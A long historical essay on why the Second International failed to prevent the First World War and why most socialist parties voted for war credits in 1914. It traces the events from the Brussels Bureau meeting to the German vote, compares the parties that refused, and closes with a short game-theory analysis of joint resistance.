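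According to Fabra-Ribas, Luxemburg was outraged and wanted speakers from other countries to answer Adler with examples of what their parties had done. In the afternoon, Haase told the Austrians that their passivity was wrong and would help neither their party nor peace. Glasier said they should have been willing to sacrifice their property to do their duty. Adler replied that the British, whose position was much easier, were making difficulties about sending delegates to a congress two weeks early.

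The meeting's main business was deciding when and where to hold the congress. Haase proposed holding it in Paris as soon as possible, to prove that the International was alive. The British objected that few delegates could arrive in time, and Hardie added that the existing agenda was of lasting interest "whereas the war may pass". Vandervelde remarked that if the powers took as long to organise a war as the delegates were taking to organise against one, everyone could sleep in peace. The Bureau then voted to hold the congress on 9 August, with the British and Italians against, although its communiqué to the press described the decision as unanimous.

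Angelica Balabanoff, one of the Italian delegates, asked why the Bureau could not decide on action immediately. She feared that the congress would be only a demonstration. Jaurès answered that the congress was sovereign and that cancelling it would disappoint the workers. He thought the parties would act together only if a full congress persuaded them to. He was right that the Bureau lacked authority, but this meant the International could decide nothing for eleven days.

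The delegates discussed the general strike only as a possible item on the congress's agenda. Haase wanted the congress to avoid subjects on which the parties disagreed, including the strike. Jaurès said that the French had instructions to raise it and that handling such disagreements was a matter of tact. The delegates made "The war and the proletariat" the first item and did not discuss the strike further.

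Oddino Morgari of the Italian party did promise a strike, although the official minutes record him as unable to predict how Italian workers would respond to a general strike. In Grimm's notes, he expected one if war broke out. In Fabra-Ribas's report, he said that his party had told the Italian government it would call a strike at once if Italy supported Austria. Grimm and Fabra-Ribas were delegates writing independently, so their accounts are more credible here than the minutes, which a tired clerk took down during the last speech of a long day.

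On the morning of 30 July the Bureau adopted a resolution that Haase had presented. It called on workers in all the countries concerned to intensify their demonstrations for peace and for arbitration between Austria and Serbia. The Germans were to press their government to restrain Austria, and the French theirs to restrain Russia. The Bureau also accepted Vaillant's suggestion that socialists in neutral countries should ask their governments to propose arbitration. Vandervelde promised to see the head of the Belgian cabinet that day.

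### What the delegates never discussed

Nobody at the meeting asked what the parties should do if a general war broke out before 9 August. Kautsky, who was there, wrote six years later that he found this surprising. The minutes contain no discussion of how deputies should vote on war credits, or of who might call for joint action if the congress could not meet. When Kautsky pointed out that the congress might not be able to meet in Paris, the Bureau authorised its executive only to make other arrangements for the congress.

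Haase told the delegates that the congress could not take place if Germany and France were drawn into a conflict, and he used this to argue for an early date. He does not seem to have asked what would happen if even the early date came too late.

Most of the socialist leaders in Brussels thought there was still time. Joll quotes an article in which Glasier wrote that no one there, including the Germans, expected a break between the great powers until diplomacy had been exhausted. As he was leaving, Jaurès told Vandervelde that the crisis would have its ups and downs, like the 1911 Agadir dispute between France and Germany over Morocco. He had two hours before his train and suggested going to the museum to see the Flemish primitives.

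The delegates also failed to notice how differently they saw the coming war. Haase told the afternoon session that Germany wanted peace, "but if Russia intervenes Germany must also intervene". That evening, at a rally of thousands in Brussels, he announced that the German proletariat wanted Germany to stay out even if Russia intervened. Haase may have been predicting what the government would do in the first statement and stating what the party wanted in the second. But Charles Rappoport, a French socialist who talked with him over lunch, remembered him saying that the Russian knout was to the Germans what the Prussian boot was to the French.

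Jaurès told the same rally that the French government wanted peace and that French socialists did not need to force that policy on it. He asked how the German government could have been unaware of Austria's ultimatum. In the meeting, Haase had conceded that his government might not have been consulted, but said it had closed its eyes. So each man was inclined to believe the better account of his own government, and neither seems to have drawn any conclusion from this.

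La Chesnais thinks Haase was bluffing, playing down Germany's guilt to avoid admitting to the French how little his party could do about it. La Chesnais was writing as a French partisan in wartime, and he could not know what Haase privately believed. But he is right that Haase said less against the German government when he spoke in Brussels than *Vorwärts* had printed four days earlier.

### What the German government already knew

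Albert Südekum, a Reichstag deputy on the SPD's right, talked with Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg and then consulted Ebert, Braun, Müller and two others. On 29 July, the day the Bureau met, he wrote to the chancellor to confirm what he had told him, that no strike, sabotage or similar action "was planned or need be feared" (quoted in Buse, *Ebert and the Coming of World War I*).

Bethmann Hollweg passed this on to the Prussian ministers on 30 July, telling them that there was nothing particular to fear from the party's leaders and that there would be no talk of a general strike. Haase was still in Brussels, helping to draft an international appeal for more pressure on the German government while his colleagues were telling that government how limited the pressure would be. Nobody has established whether he knew about Südekum's letter.

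The assurance was probably true, since the party had never agreed to a strike and had not prepared for one. Its leaders were instead preparing to protect the organisation. On 30 July, after a newspaper wrongly reported that Germany had mobilised, they sent Ebert and Braun to Switzerland so that someone could run the party if the government suppressed it. Buse points out that the leaders had misjudged the government, which was neither working for peace nor about to act against them.

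The German unions settled their position before the SPD did. At the end of July, Legien telegraphed the union federations of other countries to ask where they stood. According to Buse, the German unions had made their wartime preparations by 1 August. On 2 August, after talks with government officials, their leaders agreed to call off strikes and stop strike pay for the duration of the war. A strike was therefore no longer an option when the SPD's deputies decided how to vote on the war credits.

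### The killing of Jaurès

Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, hours after the delegates had left Brussels. On 31 July Germany declared a "state of imminent danger of war". Joll describes Jaurès in the French parliament, sending for a larger dictionary in the hope that the German term had a milder meaning.

Jaurès spent the rest of that afternoon pressing ministers to restrain Russia. He may have seen the prime minister, René Viviani, and he did see Abel Ferry, the under-secretary for foreign affairs. A friend later claimed that Ferry asked Jaurès what he would do if war came, and that Jaurès said he would go on campaigning for peace. Only Ferry and Jaurès were in the room, so the story is weak evidence of what Jaurès would have done.

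That evening Jaurès went to his newspaper's office and then to supper with colleagues at a nearby café, where a young nationalist named Raoul Villain shot him dead. Joll found no evidence for the rumours that the French government or the Russian ambassador had arranged it. Villain seems to have acted alone, after reading in nationalist newspapers that Jaurès was a traitor.

France and Germany ordered general mobilisation on 1 August. In a short circular, his last before the International broke apart, Huysmans told the member parties that the Paris congress was postponed "until further notice".

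In Berlin the government had banned demonstrations. The SPD's executive, which had called for mass meetings a week earlier, responded on 1 August with a manifesto drafted by Südekum. The executive declared that the workers had done their duty to the end and that events had been too strong for them, and it did not protest against the ban.

### Müller's journey to Paris

The German and French parties tried once to find out how each other would vote. On 31 July the SPD's executive sent one of its members, Hermann Müller, to Brussels and then to Paris. He reached Huysmans's house early on 1 August and learned that Jaurès was dead. Müller and Huysmans drove on to Paris with Henri de Man, a young Belgian socialist who interpreted for them, and met the French deputies that evening. Guesde and Vaillant could not attend.

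Accounts of the mission's purpose conflict. Joll describes it as a last attempt to coordinate the two parties. Buse writes that Müller went to tell the French that the congress was off, not to agree on joint action. Buse relies on an explanation that Müller gave the party press in March 1915, the same month de Man published his own account in Jaurès's old newspaper. By then the SPD had voted for credits twice, and Müller had reason to play down his errand. He may well have carried the message about the congress, but all the detailed accounts say he spent hours discussing the credits.

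The SPD's deputies had not yet met, so Müller, by his own account, told the French that he could give only a personal view. He said that there was strong opposition in the group to voting for the credits and some talk of abstaining, as Bebel had done in 1870, but that some deputies were ready to vote in favour. Whatever the group decided, all its members would vote the same way. He also said that he thought a vote in favour was "out of the question", but later maintained that he had meant this only for the case where both parties adopted a common policy.

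The French socialists told Müller that they could not vote against war credits if Germany attacked France. This surprised him. He gave the usual German view that Russia was the danger, and said the French ought to be holding back the war party in St Petersburg. By the end, the only common course either side could imagine was for both to abstain. They agreed to see whether this was possible, but both stressed that they were not promising it.

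The Spectator's *The Remaking of a Mind* (1920), a short review of de Man's memoir, describes a firmer offer, in which the Germans promised at least to abstain. The reviewer also writes that two Germans made the trip, but only one did. Joll compared Müller's report with three accounts by de Man and one by a French participant, and found no record of a promise in any of them. The review does report de Man's opinion that the Germans acted in good faith and changed their minds when they got home.

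Müller, the SPD's envoy, left Paris in the early hours of 2 August. French police twice arrested him as a suspected spy, and he crossed the Belgian frontier on foot. By that afternoon the SPD's leaders in Berlin had agreed only that a party of their size could not abstain. They had ruled out abstention, the only common policy left, before Müller could report that the French might consider it.

### The German vote

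The SPD's leaders argued about the war credits from 31 July to 3 August, and at one session Richard Fischer, the manager of *Vorwärts*, burst into tears. Haase and Ledebour wanted to vote against the credits. Kautsky, who was not a deputy, favoured abstaining for a time. Scheidemann had already decided that rejecting the credits would be dangerous, and he put off a decision until the full parliamentary group could meet.

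At noon on 3 August Bethmann Hollweg read the leaders of all the parties the speech he planned to give the next day. He seemed to assume the vote would be unanimous, and the socialists had to admit they had not made up their minds. Müller arrived at the Reichstag late that afternoon and told the socialist deputies what the French had said. That evening they voted 78 to 14 to support the credits. Haase, Ledebour and Karl Liebknecht, a well-known anti-militarist, were in the minority.

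On 4 August the whole group voted in favour except Fritz Kunert, who slipped out of the chamber beforehand. As the group's chairman, Haase read out the statement explaining the decision, which he had opposed. An editor's note to the German text, Haase (1914), *Stellungnahme der SPD-Reichstagsfraktion (4. August 1914)*, says the majority forced him to do it, while Joll writes that he sacrificed his own beliefs to the party's solidarity.

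An English version appears in Haase (1914), *The Socialists Support the War (August 4, 1914)*. The group blamed the war on imperialist policies that the party had always opposed. But it argued that the war was now a fact, that the deputies were deciding only on the means of defending the country, and that a Russian victory would put Germany's future freedom at risk. It claimed that the International was on its side, having always accepted that a nation may defend itself. The group condemned any war of conquest and demanded peace as soon as Germany was secure and its opponents were willing.

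The group had some justification for saying this, because the Stuttgart resolution did not mention defensive wars. The group's demand for an early peace also resembles the first half of the duty the resolution set for wartime, but its statement omits the second half, which was to use the crisis to bring down capitalist rule.

The statement is also odd in naming only Russia as a threat, since Germany had declared war on France the day before. In the same sitting, before they voted, the socialists heard Bethmann Hollweg announce that Germany was violating Belgian neutrality. La Chesnais complains that not one of them stood up to object.

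### France, Belgium, Britain and Austria

The French socialist deputies voted unanimously for their own government's war credits on 4 August, the day of Jaurès's funeral. Joll found no sign of a struggle like the one in Berlin. The CGT did not call the strike its newspaper had threatened. The government had decided on 30 July not to use the Carnet B, its list of agitators to arrest on mobilisation. Within a month Guesde and Marcel Sembat, who had both been delegates at Brussels, were ministers in a government of national defence.

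The decision was simpler in Belgium, which German troops invaded on 4 August. Vandervelde, the president of the International's Bureau, immediately accepted a place in the government. On 11 August he wrote to the leader of the Mensheviks, one of the two wings of Russian Social Democracy, urging them to support the allied cause.

British labour leaders opposed the war until their government entered it. On 2 August they held a large rally in Trafalgar Square, which the social reformer Beatrice Webb called "undignified and futile" in her diary. Marx Memorial Library's *Socialist Support for the War* dates their change of position to the declaration of war on 4 August. By the end of the month the Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress had declared an industrial truce and were helping to recruit soldiers.

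The Austrian Social Democrats never voted on war credits, because the government had suspended parliament in March 1914 and did not recall it until 1917. Joll is therefore mistaken in writing that they voted for the credits. The best evidence of their position is a leading article in their newspaper on 5 August, headed "The Day of the German Nation", which praised the German party's vote. Among the monarchy's other socialists, the Poles were enthusiastic about a war against the tsar, and the Czechs avoided taking a position.

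### The parties that did not support the war

Serbia had a stronger claim to be fighting in self-defence than any of the great powers, because Austria had attacked it first, but its two socialist deputies still voted against war credits. They condemned the Austrian ultimatum, but also Serbian nationalism and the secret diplomacy of the great powers. Like the SPD in Germany, they could not affect the result.

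In the Russian parliament, the Duma, the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks put aside their quarrel for the vote on war credits. They abstained and disclaimed all responsibility for the war. Joll counts fourteen Social Democrats, joined by eleven members of Alexander Kerensky's Labour group. He first says they voted against the credits, but his later statement that they abstained is correct. At the Brussels meeting, the Menshevik Pavel Axelrod had said that war would bring revolution in Russia, and the Social Democrats were soon working for one.

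Italy was allied to Germany and Austria, so its socialists had good reason to fear that their government would join the war. Their deputies and party leaders met on 27 July and demanded neutrality. The government stayed neutral, so the party never had to test whether it could carry out the strike that Morgari had described. It expelled Benito Mussolini, the editor of its newspaper, when he began campaigning for war that autumn, and it still refused its support when Italy entered the war in May 1915. By then its leaders had watched the war from outside for nine months, which the German and French parties had no chance to do.

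The Independent Labour Party (ILP), which belonged to the larger Labour Party but had its own organisation and newspaper, opposed the war. Ramsay MacDonald, an ILP member, resigned as chairman of the Labour MPs on 5 August, when they decided to support the government's request for credits. Not all of the ILP's MPs agreed with him. Hardie had campaigned since 1910 for a strike against war, but neither he nor the ILP was able to start one. He opposed the war until he died in 1915.

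### The first German votes against credits

The SPD required its deputies to vote together, and in August 1914 all fourteen opponents of the war credits obeyed the rule or, at most, stayed away. Liebknecht was the first to break it, in December 1914, when he cast the only vote against new credits. Seventeen deputies had opposed them in the group's private meeting.

According to Mühlhausen, the number against the credits in the party's later private votes rose to 23 in March 1915, 36 in August and 44 in December, when 66 were in favour. The minority had grown from 15 per cent of those voting to 40 per cent in sixteen months. That December, twenty SPD deputies also voted against the credits in the Reichstag, after reading out a statement against the party's truce with the government. More than half of the 44 were therefore still unwilling to vote against their party in public.

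The party's right wing wanted the dissenters expelled, but the leadership refused. In March 1916 Haase spoke in the Reichstag against an emergency budget, and the dissenters formed a separate parliamentary group, which he led.

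## Why did most of the parties support the war?

The leaders of the largest parties had long accepted that a country under attack could defend itself. In August 1914 most of them believed, or persuaded themselves, that their own country was defending itself. They also had big legal organisations that they did not want to lose. These reasons probably explain most of their support for the war, but historians have argued about the question for a century, and some of the better-known explanations fit poorly with the parties that refused.

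### Preventing the war and supporting it

Haupt separates the International's "failure" to prevent the war from its "collapse", when most socialists decided to accept the war and help fight it, and the two need different explanations.

By August the parties probably could not have stopped the war. A few monarchs, ministers and generals made the decisions, mostly in secret, and the German vote came only twelve days after Austria's ultimatum. *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’* (Mulholland, 2015) cites the view of G. D. H. Cole, an English historian of socialism, that the collapse was quite foreseeable because the socialists had no workable strategy for preventing mobilisation. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had told Bebel in 1882 that a European war would submerge the German party in a wave of chauvinism.

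The SPD had some effect on how the German government went to war. According to Haupt, Bethmann Hollweg knew that the party would oppose a war of aggression but would very probably support a war against a Russian attack, so he took care to make Russia look responsible. He would hardly have done this if the socialists' support had not mattered to him. But there is no sign that he changed anything beyond the presentation of his policy.

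None of this explains why the parties voted to fund the war. Even if they could not stop it, they could have voted against the funding, as the two Serbian deputies did.

### Did the leaders betray their members?

Luxemburg called the German vote "a betrayal of the most elementary principles of international socialism". Lenin blamed opportunism, by which he meant giving up the movement's long-term aims for small gains under the existing system. *Imperialist War and the Question of Peace*, a Marxist study of his writings, identifies an article from the summer of 1915 as his fullest account. In it, he argued that the leaders' acceptance of "defence of the fatherland" grew out of tendencies that had existed in the parties for years. Marxist Left Review's *From Marx to Lenin* gives a modern version of this argument, in which party and union leaders had slowly accommodated themselves to capitalism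 and come to identify with their own states.

Other writers have argued nearly the opposite, that workers became enthusiastic for war and their leaders followed them. Fairly good evidence now contradicts this, at least for Germany in July 1914.

Wegner's *Die Antikriegsproteste der deutschen Arbeiter am Vorabend des Ersten Weltkrieges* gives attendance figures for the anti-war meetings of 28 and 29 July. At least 750,000 people took part across Germany, on two working days, and Wegner thinks the real total was probably above a million, roughly the SPD's membership. In Dresden 35,000 people went to ten meetings. In Leipzig the local socialist newspaper counted at least 50,000, about a tenth of the city's population, and only 60 at a pro-war rally. Even in Königsberg, in the province most exposed to a Russian attack, 5,000 people met despite a ban.

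Most of these figures come from socialist newspapers, which had a reason to exaggerate. In greater Berlin the police counted 27,400 people in the halls, while the numbers printed in *Vorwärts* imply more than 50,000. But even if the newspapers reported twice the true size of every crowd in the country, about 375,000 people still turned out.

The patriotic crowds of those days are better remembered. The socialist press described them as students and lower-middle-class men, and Wegner argues that the police helped them by letting them march through city centres, where the cameras were, while breaking up workers' processions, sometimes with sabres. Mulholland quotes Philipp Scheidemann, who had wanted the SPD to vote for the credits, as later recalling that the vast majority of the people had been against war. His recollection carries some weight, because a popular demand for war would have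 been a convenient excuse for him.

There is also some evidence that the leaders held their members back. On the evening of 28 July, about 2,000 people gathered outside the offices of *Vorwärts* to protest. The police drove them away, and representatives of the party executive told them to go home. The SPD had always preferred orderly meetings in halls to unplanned marches, so the representatives may have been acting more from habit than policy. But that same week, Südekum assured the chancellor that the party planned no strikes.

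On the other side, historians often quote Kautsky's letter to Victor Adler of 25 July. Kautsky wrote that this was the moment for a mass strike in Austria, but that there was "not the slightest sign of any protest campaign by the masses". The letter is decent evidence about Vienna, but it is poor evidence about Berlin because Kautsky was writing about Austria, where Adler himself reported that the war with Serbia was popular, and because he wrote it three days before the big German meetings.

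Kautsky later used the mood of the masses to excuse the leaders' inactivity. Haupt replies that large peace movements had never been purely spontaneous. Somebody had to call the meetings, and in July 1914 the leaders did so timidly.

Haupt does think that workers were less ready to protest than in 1912. He suggests that they took up anti-war slogans most eagerly when they were already striking over wages and prices, as many were between 1910 and 1912. Strikes declined after 1913, and so did the parties' peace campaigns. He offers this as a line of research rather than a finding.

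The July protests do not show what the same people would have done in August. They were protesting against a war that their government could still have avoided, and Wegner notes that they appealed to that government more often than to workers abroad. Few workers left letters or diaries from these weeks. In France, some socialists who later opposed the war remembered 1 August as the day everyone lost their heads, while others remembered nationalism sweeping the country on 31 July and making resistance impossible. Haupt suspects that the wave of patriotism mostly followed mobilisation and grew partly because the parties had given up. If he is right, most of the patriotism that some people blame for the collapse came after it.

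Lenin himself later moved some way from the idea that ordinary members had been willing to resist the war. In 1922, in instructions quoted by Haupt, he told a Soviet delegation to a conference at The Hague to explain that ordinary workers' organisations are "utterly helpless" when war is imminent, and that most working people will inevitably settle the question of national defence in favour of their own ruling class. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the leaders alone were to blame.

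It is also difficult to blame the moderates, because some of the party's left came to support the war too. *World War I* (Lewis 2014) describes how several prominent members of the SPD's left became enthusiasts for a German victory. Paul Lensch, a former editor of the radical Leipzig newspaper, argued against the war credits in the private meeting on 3 August. By January 1915 he had published a book that described the war as a revolution because it might break Britain's dominance of the world. Lensch later said that the collapse of the International, not German victories, had changed his mind.

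A socialist's place on the left or right of the movement was a poor guide to how he would respond to the war. In France, Guesde joined the government, and Hervé, who had demanded an insurrection against any war, supported national defence by 1914. *The CGT in 1914* (2014) adds that the war also broke the revolutionary syndicalists and the anarchists, who wanted to overthrow capitalism through unions or direct action and had never accepted the International's kind of Marxism.

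So the SPD's members did not push their leaders towards war in July, but it is much less certain whether they would have supported those leaders in resisting it in August.

### Had workers become part of the nation?

*The Communist Manifesto* said in 1848 that workers had no country. By 1914 many workers could vote, had a state pension or accident insurance, and had spent several years in a state school and served in the army. One explanation of the collapse is that they had come to think of the state as partly theirs.

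Van der Linden (1988), in *The National Integration of European Working Classes (1871–1914)*, compared Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia on seven factors that might have tied workers to the nation: economic growth, international prestige, connections between regions, compulsory schooling, the right to vote, the role of the army and social insurance. The factors favouring integration were clustered in Britain, Germany and France and to some extent lacking in Italy and Russia, which matches how the parties divided in 1914. Van der Linden called his results provisional, and five countries are too few for firm conclusions about seven factors.

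He also quotes the German political scientist Wolfgang Abendroth, who similarly argued that parties generally stayed against the war if they had not yet become large, long-established legal organisations, while nearly all the institutionalised mass parties gave in to their governments. *The First World War* (1996) quotes Eric Hobsbawm, who thought the masses stayed indifferent or hostile to the war only where the state had hardly begun to win over poor citizens, as in Italy, or had little chance of doing so, as among the Czechs. The article doubts that workers elsewhere were as keen, or as spontaneously keen, as Hobsbawm supposed.

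Slow changes over forty years cannot explain a reversal in one week. German workers had the same schooling and insurance on 28 July, when they filled the halls to protest, as on 4 August. Those changes could explain why somebody who opposed the war while it was avoidable would still answer the call-up once it had begun, but that is not a reversal, because a person can think a war stupid and still not want to lose it.

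Integration may explain the leaders better than the members. Eduard David, a leading spokesman of the SPD's pro-war majority, told the party's 1917 congress that the vote of 4 August had been a decision that "the state to which we belong is worth defending". He connected it with the choice to improve capitalist society gradually. Niemann's *Die Debatte um Kriegsursachen und Kriegsschuld in der deutschen Sozialdemokratie* reports the speech with evident distaste, but David was proud of it. Supporting the war also brought the Social Democrats greater political legitimacy and social acceptance, according to an editors' note to Haase's statement of 4 August. After the harassment of earlier decades, that must have been attractive.

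### Did each party believe its war was defensive?

Mulholland argues that the socialists of 1914 were trying to apply their principles and had not abandoned them. On this view, anyone who had listened to Bebel and Jaurès should have expected what the leaders did.

Socialists had supported wars before 1914. In 1870, when France appeared to have attacked Germany, the great majority of German Social Democrats supported national defence. Marx and Engels had also taken sides in wars between states. According to *Distrust your government* (Mulholland, 2024), they judged wars by how the outcome would affect democracy and the workers' movement, and they favoured war against Russia in 1848–49 and a British and French victory in the Crimean War. A German socialist who wanted the tsar beaten in 1914 could therefore cite Marx and Engels in support.

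The argument for national defence was easiest to make in Belgium and France, where Germany was plainly the attacker. French socialists also had a revolutionary tradition of taking up arms to defend the republic, which made national defence seem like part of socialism.

Germany had a weaker claim to be the victim. It declared war on Russia on 1 August, although Russia had ordered general mobilisation two days earlier. People have confused the sequence ever since, and Niemann complains that a 2012 history of the SPD still has Russia declaring war on Germany. The SPD's newspaper had written in July that the chancellor was backing Austria, so its readers already had reason to doubt that Germany was simply the victim.

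Some of the leaders later said that the government had fooled them. Eduard Bernstein, the party's best-known advocate of gradual reform, said that they had been "soaped" (taken in). Kautsky had seen the official files by February 1919, when he proposed that German socialists agree to say that the government had deceived them and that they had therefore followed a disastrous policy. At the party congress that June, Bernstein called 3 and 4 August 1914 the blackest day of his political life, and delegates shouted him down. Most of the leaders continued to defend the vote.

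Deception alone cannot explain the support. In late August 1914 Bernstein wrote that, whatever socialists thought about how the war had begun, a German victory was necessary because defeat would set the country's development back by decades. This argument would apply equally to a war Germany had started. Niemann also cites a report by David from 15 August 1914 that colleagues in the Reichstag's presiding body had apparently convinced Scheidemann of the need for a preventive war. If so, Scheidemann called the war defensive in public while privately holding a looser idea of defence.

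Liebknecht (1914) rejected the defence altogether in *Liebknecht's Protest Against the War Credits*. He wrote in December that none of the peoples involved had wanted the war, which he called "a war for capitalist domination of the world markets". The Reichstag suppressed his protest and no German newspaper printed it. So by then most party members could not easily read the case against the official account, even from one of their own deputies.

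The belief that the war was defensive fits the evidence from Germany, France and Belgium better than any other explanation, as long as we allow that the belief may have been self-serving. People who dreaded a split in the party or a return to illegality had strong reasons to accept it, because it let them avoid both. The doctrine of national defence allowed them to support a defensive war, but did not require them to stop asking who had attacked whom.

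### Were they afraid for their organisations?

The German leaders feared suppression enough that Ebert and Braun left for Zürich with the party's funds at the end of July. Henri de Man, the young Belgian who later interpreted for Müller in Paris, remembered the leaders at Brussels talking above all about the danger to their organisations. They worried that the authorities would close the offices and muzzle the press, and that the army would take the delivery vans.

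The leaders had spent decades building these organisations, often under police harassment, and their members depended on them for newspapers, legal help and strike pay. The leaders also had reason to fear a crackdown. On 29 July the Kaiser wrote in the margin of a telegram that if the demonstrations continued he would declare a state of emergency and "have the leaders arrested, the lot of them". Bethmann Hollweg preferred to win the socialists over, and wanted the army to restrain its own "Socialist-eaters", the officers who were eager to make arrests. The party's leaders could not be certain which approach would prevail.

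Fear can easily explain why the SPD did not strike, since a strike during mobilisation would have given the Kaiser an excuse to suppress the party. It explains the vote for war credits less well, because the deputies could have just abstained and read out a protest. We cannot know how the government would have reacted to that in August 1914. It did not ban the party when twenty SPD deputies voted against new credits in December 1915, but by then most of the party was supporting the war, which probably protected the rest.

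Fear of repression is also a poor explanation for why parties in other countries supported the war. Nobody was threatening to dissolve the Belgian party, whose worry was the invading army, and the French party faced no known threat of that kind either. French union leaders did have reason to be afraid, because of the Carnet B. Fear gave them, like the German unions, a good reason not to attempt a general strike.

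### Did surprise, or the empty pledge, decide the vote?

Haupt stresses that the leaders misread the crisis. Europe had avoided a general war during the Bosnian crisis, the Agadir crisis and two Balkan wars, and they expected the diplomats to prevent one again. Radicals made the same mistake as moderates. Julian Karski, on the far left of the SPD, studied the stock exchange prices of 23 July and concluded that there was no serious danger of war. On 28 July Luxemburg wrote that there was every reason to think the German government was not ready for war.

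This explains much of what happened in July, including why the Brussels meeting made no plan for a general war. It also explains why the German deputies had only about three days to decide the most important vote of their lives. It does not explain why they voted to support the war, because by 3 August nobody was still misreading the situation, and deputies who had been caught by surprise could also have voted no.

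The explanation that the pledge was empty has a similar limit. When Ebert asked on 27 July, "What shall we do now? Have we prepared more far-reaching measures?", he knew that they had not. The day before, Vaillant had told Huysmans that the International was not prepared for effective intervention. Friedrich Adler wrote in 1916 that the German party had given much attention to the danger of war but had never seriously considered its own position if war came.

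Part of the problem was that many socialists had meant their threats to work without being carried out. Mulholland cites several historians who make this point. Susan Milner calls the French syndicalists' revolutionary pacifism an "elaborate bluff" meant to influence governments. Douglas Newton argues that the British supporters of a strike against war hoped their propaganda would scare the ruling elites into peace. Such a bluff depends on governments not knowing how weak the movement is. Haupt found that the French and German police had detailed reports of discussions at every level of the workers' organisations, so by late July both governments knew how weak the movement was.

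Even so, the clause on what to do once war had begun was fairly definite, and a vote for war credits was hard to reconcile with it. The SPD had also already made an exception to the older rule against funding armies in 1913, when it supported a tax bill that paid for a larger German army, because the tax fell on property and took more from the rich. The vagueness of the Stuttgart text helped the leaders defend themselves in 1914, but it probably changed few votes.

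### The parties that refused

Serbia's two socialist deputies, Dragiša Lapčević and Triša Kaclerović, refused to vote for war credits even though Austria's attack threatened Serbia's existence as an independent state. Their refusal is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the socialists who supported the war were simply defending their countries.

In *The Bolsheviki and World Peace*, Leon Trotsky, a Russian Social Democrat then in exile, explained the reasoning behind the two deputies' vote. He thought that an Austrian victory would harm the Balkans more than a Serbian one, but that socialists still had no reason to identify their cause with the aims of the Serbian army. The deputies could hope that their country would survive and still refuse to endorse its government's war.

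The Serbian party had unusual reasons to distrust that government. The party wanted a federation of the Balkan peoples, and had watched Serbia fight two wars for territory in 1912 and 1913, which left the country entirely exhausted, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Lapčević also spoke out early. *Govor narodnog poslanika Dragiše Lapčevića 18/31. jula 1914* (Lapčević, 2011), a reprinted excerpt from his speech as a deputy, is dated 31 July, four days before the German and French votes.

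Although the party refused the credits, Dimitrije Tucović, one of its founders, served as an officer in the Serbian army and died in battle that November. The party's newspaper continued to appear into 1915, with blank spaces where the censor had cut the text. So the Serbian socialists separated defending the country from supporting the government politically, while the SPD's leaders treated them as the same thing.

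Dimitrov (1914), in *Against Military Credits*, told Bulgaria's parliament in November that his socialist group would oppose a new military credit of just over six million leva, as it had opposed earlier ones. Bulgaria had also fought in both Balkan wars, but his position was easier to hold because the country was still neutral.

Russian socialists had little reason to think their state worth defending. The tsar's police harassed them, they had no large legal organisation to protect, and their workers were still striking. Van der Linden cites figures showing that strikes peaked in Russia in 1914, after the German and French waves had passed, which fits Haupt's suggestion about strikes and peace slogans. But Georgi Plekhanov, who had introduced many Russian socialists to Marxism, supported the war from exile.

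The Italian party had time to decide, and its government was neutral. The party also had recent experience of opposing a war waged by its own country. In September 1911, its members had pushed cautious leaders into a 24-hour general strike against the invasion of Libya. Mulholland notes that few people thought the strike a success, but the party had learned what such a strike involved. Radicals took control of the party the following year. And because nobody had attacked Italy, its leaders never had to choose, as the French did, whether to support a war of national defence.

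These cases count most against the explanations that the parties were taken by surprise and that the pledge was empty. The Russian and Serbian parties had signed the same vague text as the Germans, and the Russian delegates at Brussels had been as slow as anyone to expect a general war, yet these parties refused to support it. Surprise and vagueness help to explain why the International failed to act against the war, but not why some parties supported it and others did not.

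The Serbian case also shows that an attack on their country led socialists to support a war only if they believed their government deserved their support. David believed this about Germany, but Lapčević did not believe it about Serbia, even though Serbia had a much stronger claim to be defending itself.

Radicals led the Serbian, Russian and Italian parties, which refused to support the war. This gives some support to the charge of betrayal by moderates. But radicals also led the French unions, which gave up their strike, and Ramsay MacDonald, a moderate, opposed the war in Britain.

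The two remaining explanations, workers' ties to the nation and leaders' fear for their organisations, both fit the evidence fairly well. They are hard to separate because the countries that gave workers votes and pensions were mostly the ones where socialists could build big legal parties. Serbia might have helped, but Van der Linden did not include it. Weak national feeling is also an unlikely reason for Serbian socialists' opposition to the war, since the country had just fought two wars of expansion. Their party's small size seems a more likely reason, because its two deputies could vote their consciences without putting a million members at risk.

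The case of Britain's Independent Labour Party supports the same conclusion. The party was legal, and its members lived in one of the countries where workers had most reason to feel they belonged, yet it opposed the war. It was also much smaller than the SPD and had far less to lose.

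## Could a party have gained by resisting alone?

A party probably could not have gained by resisting alone, if its leaders counted only the effects on their party and country over the next few months. It could not have stopped the war, and it might have lost its newspapers, its funds and its freedom to organise. It is harder to say whether the parties could have gained by resisting together. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to separate the parts of that question.

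### One table, two games

Two hypothetical socialist parties on opposite sides of a border must each resist the war or support it, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one party gets, in invented units, and applies equally to the other.

| | The other resists | The other supports |
|---|---|---|
| **This party resists** | 4 | 0 |
| **This party supports** | 3 | 2 |

Each party gets 4 if both resist and 2 if both support their governments. If only one resists, it gets 0 and the other party gets 3, perhaps because the other party's country wins quickly.

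This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to. If the other party is certain to resist, a party gets a payoff of 4 by resisting and 3 by supporting the war. If the other party is certain to support the war, it gets 0 by resisting and 2 by supporting the war. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both resist and one where both support the war, and the parties can get stuck in the second even though both prefer the first.

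Suppose a party thinks the other will resist with probability p. Resisting the war then brings 4p on average, and supporting it brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Resisting is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. A party that thinks the other will probably resist, but puts the chance at 60 per cent, should still support the war, because it expects 2.4 from resisting and 2.6 from supporting. A party that has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, should also support the war.

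If the payoff for supporting the war while the other party resists rises from 3 to 5, supporting brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Resisting is then better only if p is above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a party certain that the other will resist does better by supporting the war, with 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated.

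A believable promise is enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game, because a party that trusts it has no reason to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, that party would still gain by defecting, so cooperation requires either a penalty for defecting or dealings that continue long enough for the other side to retaliate.

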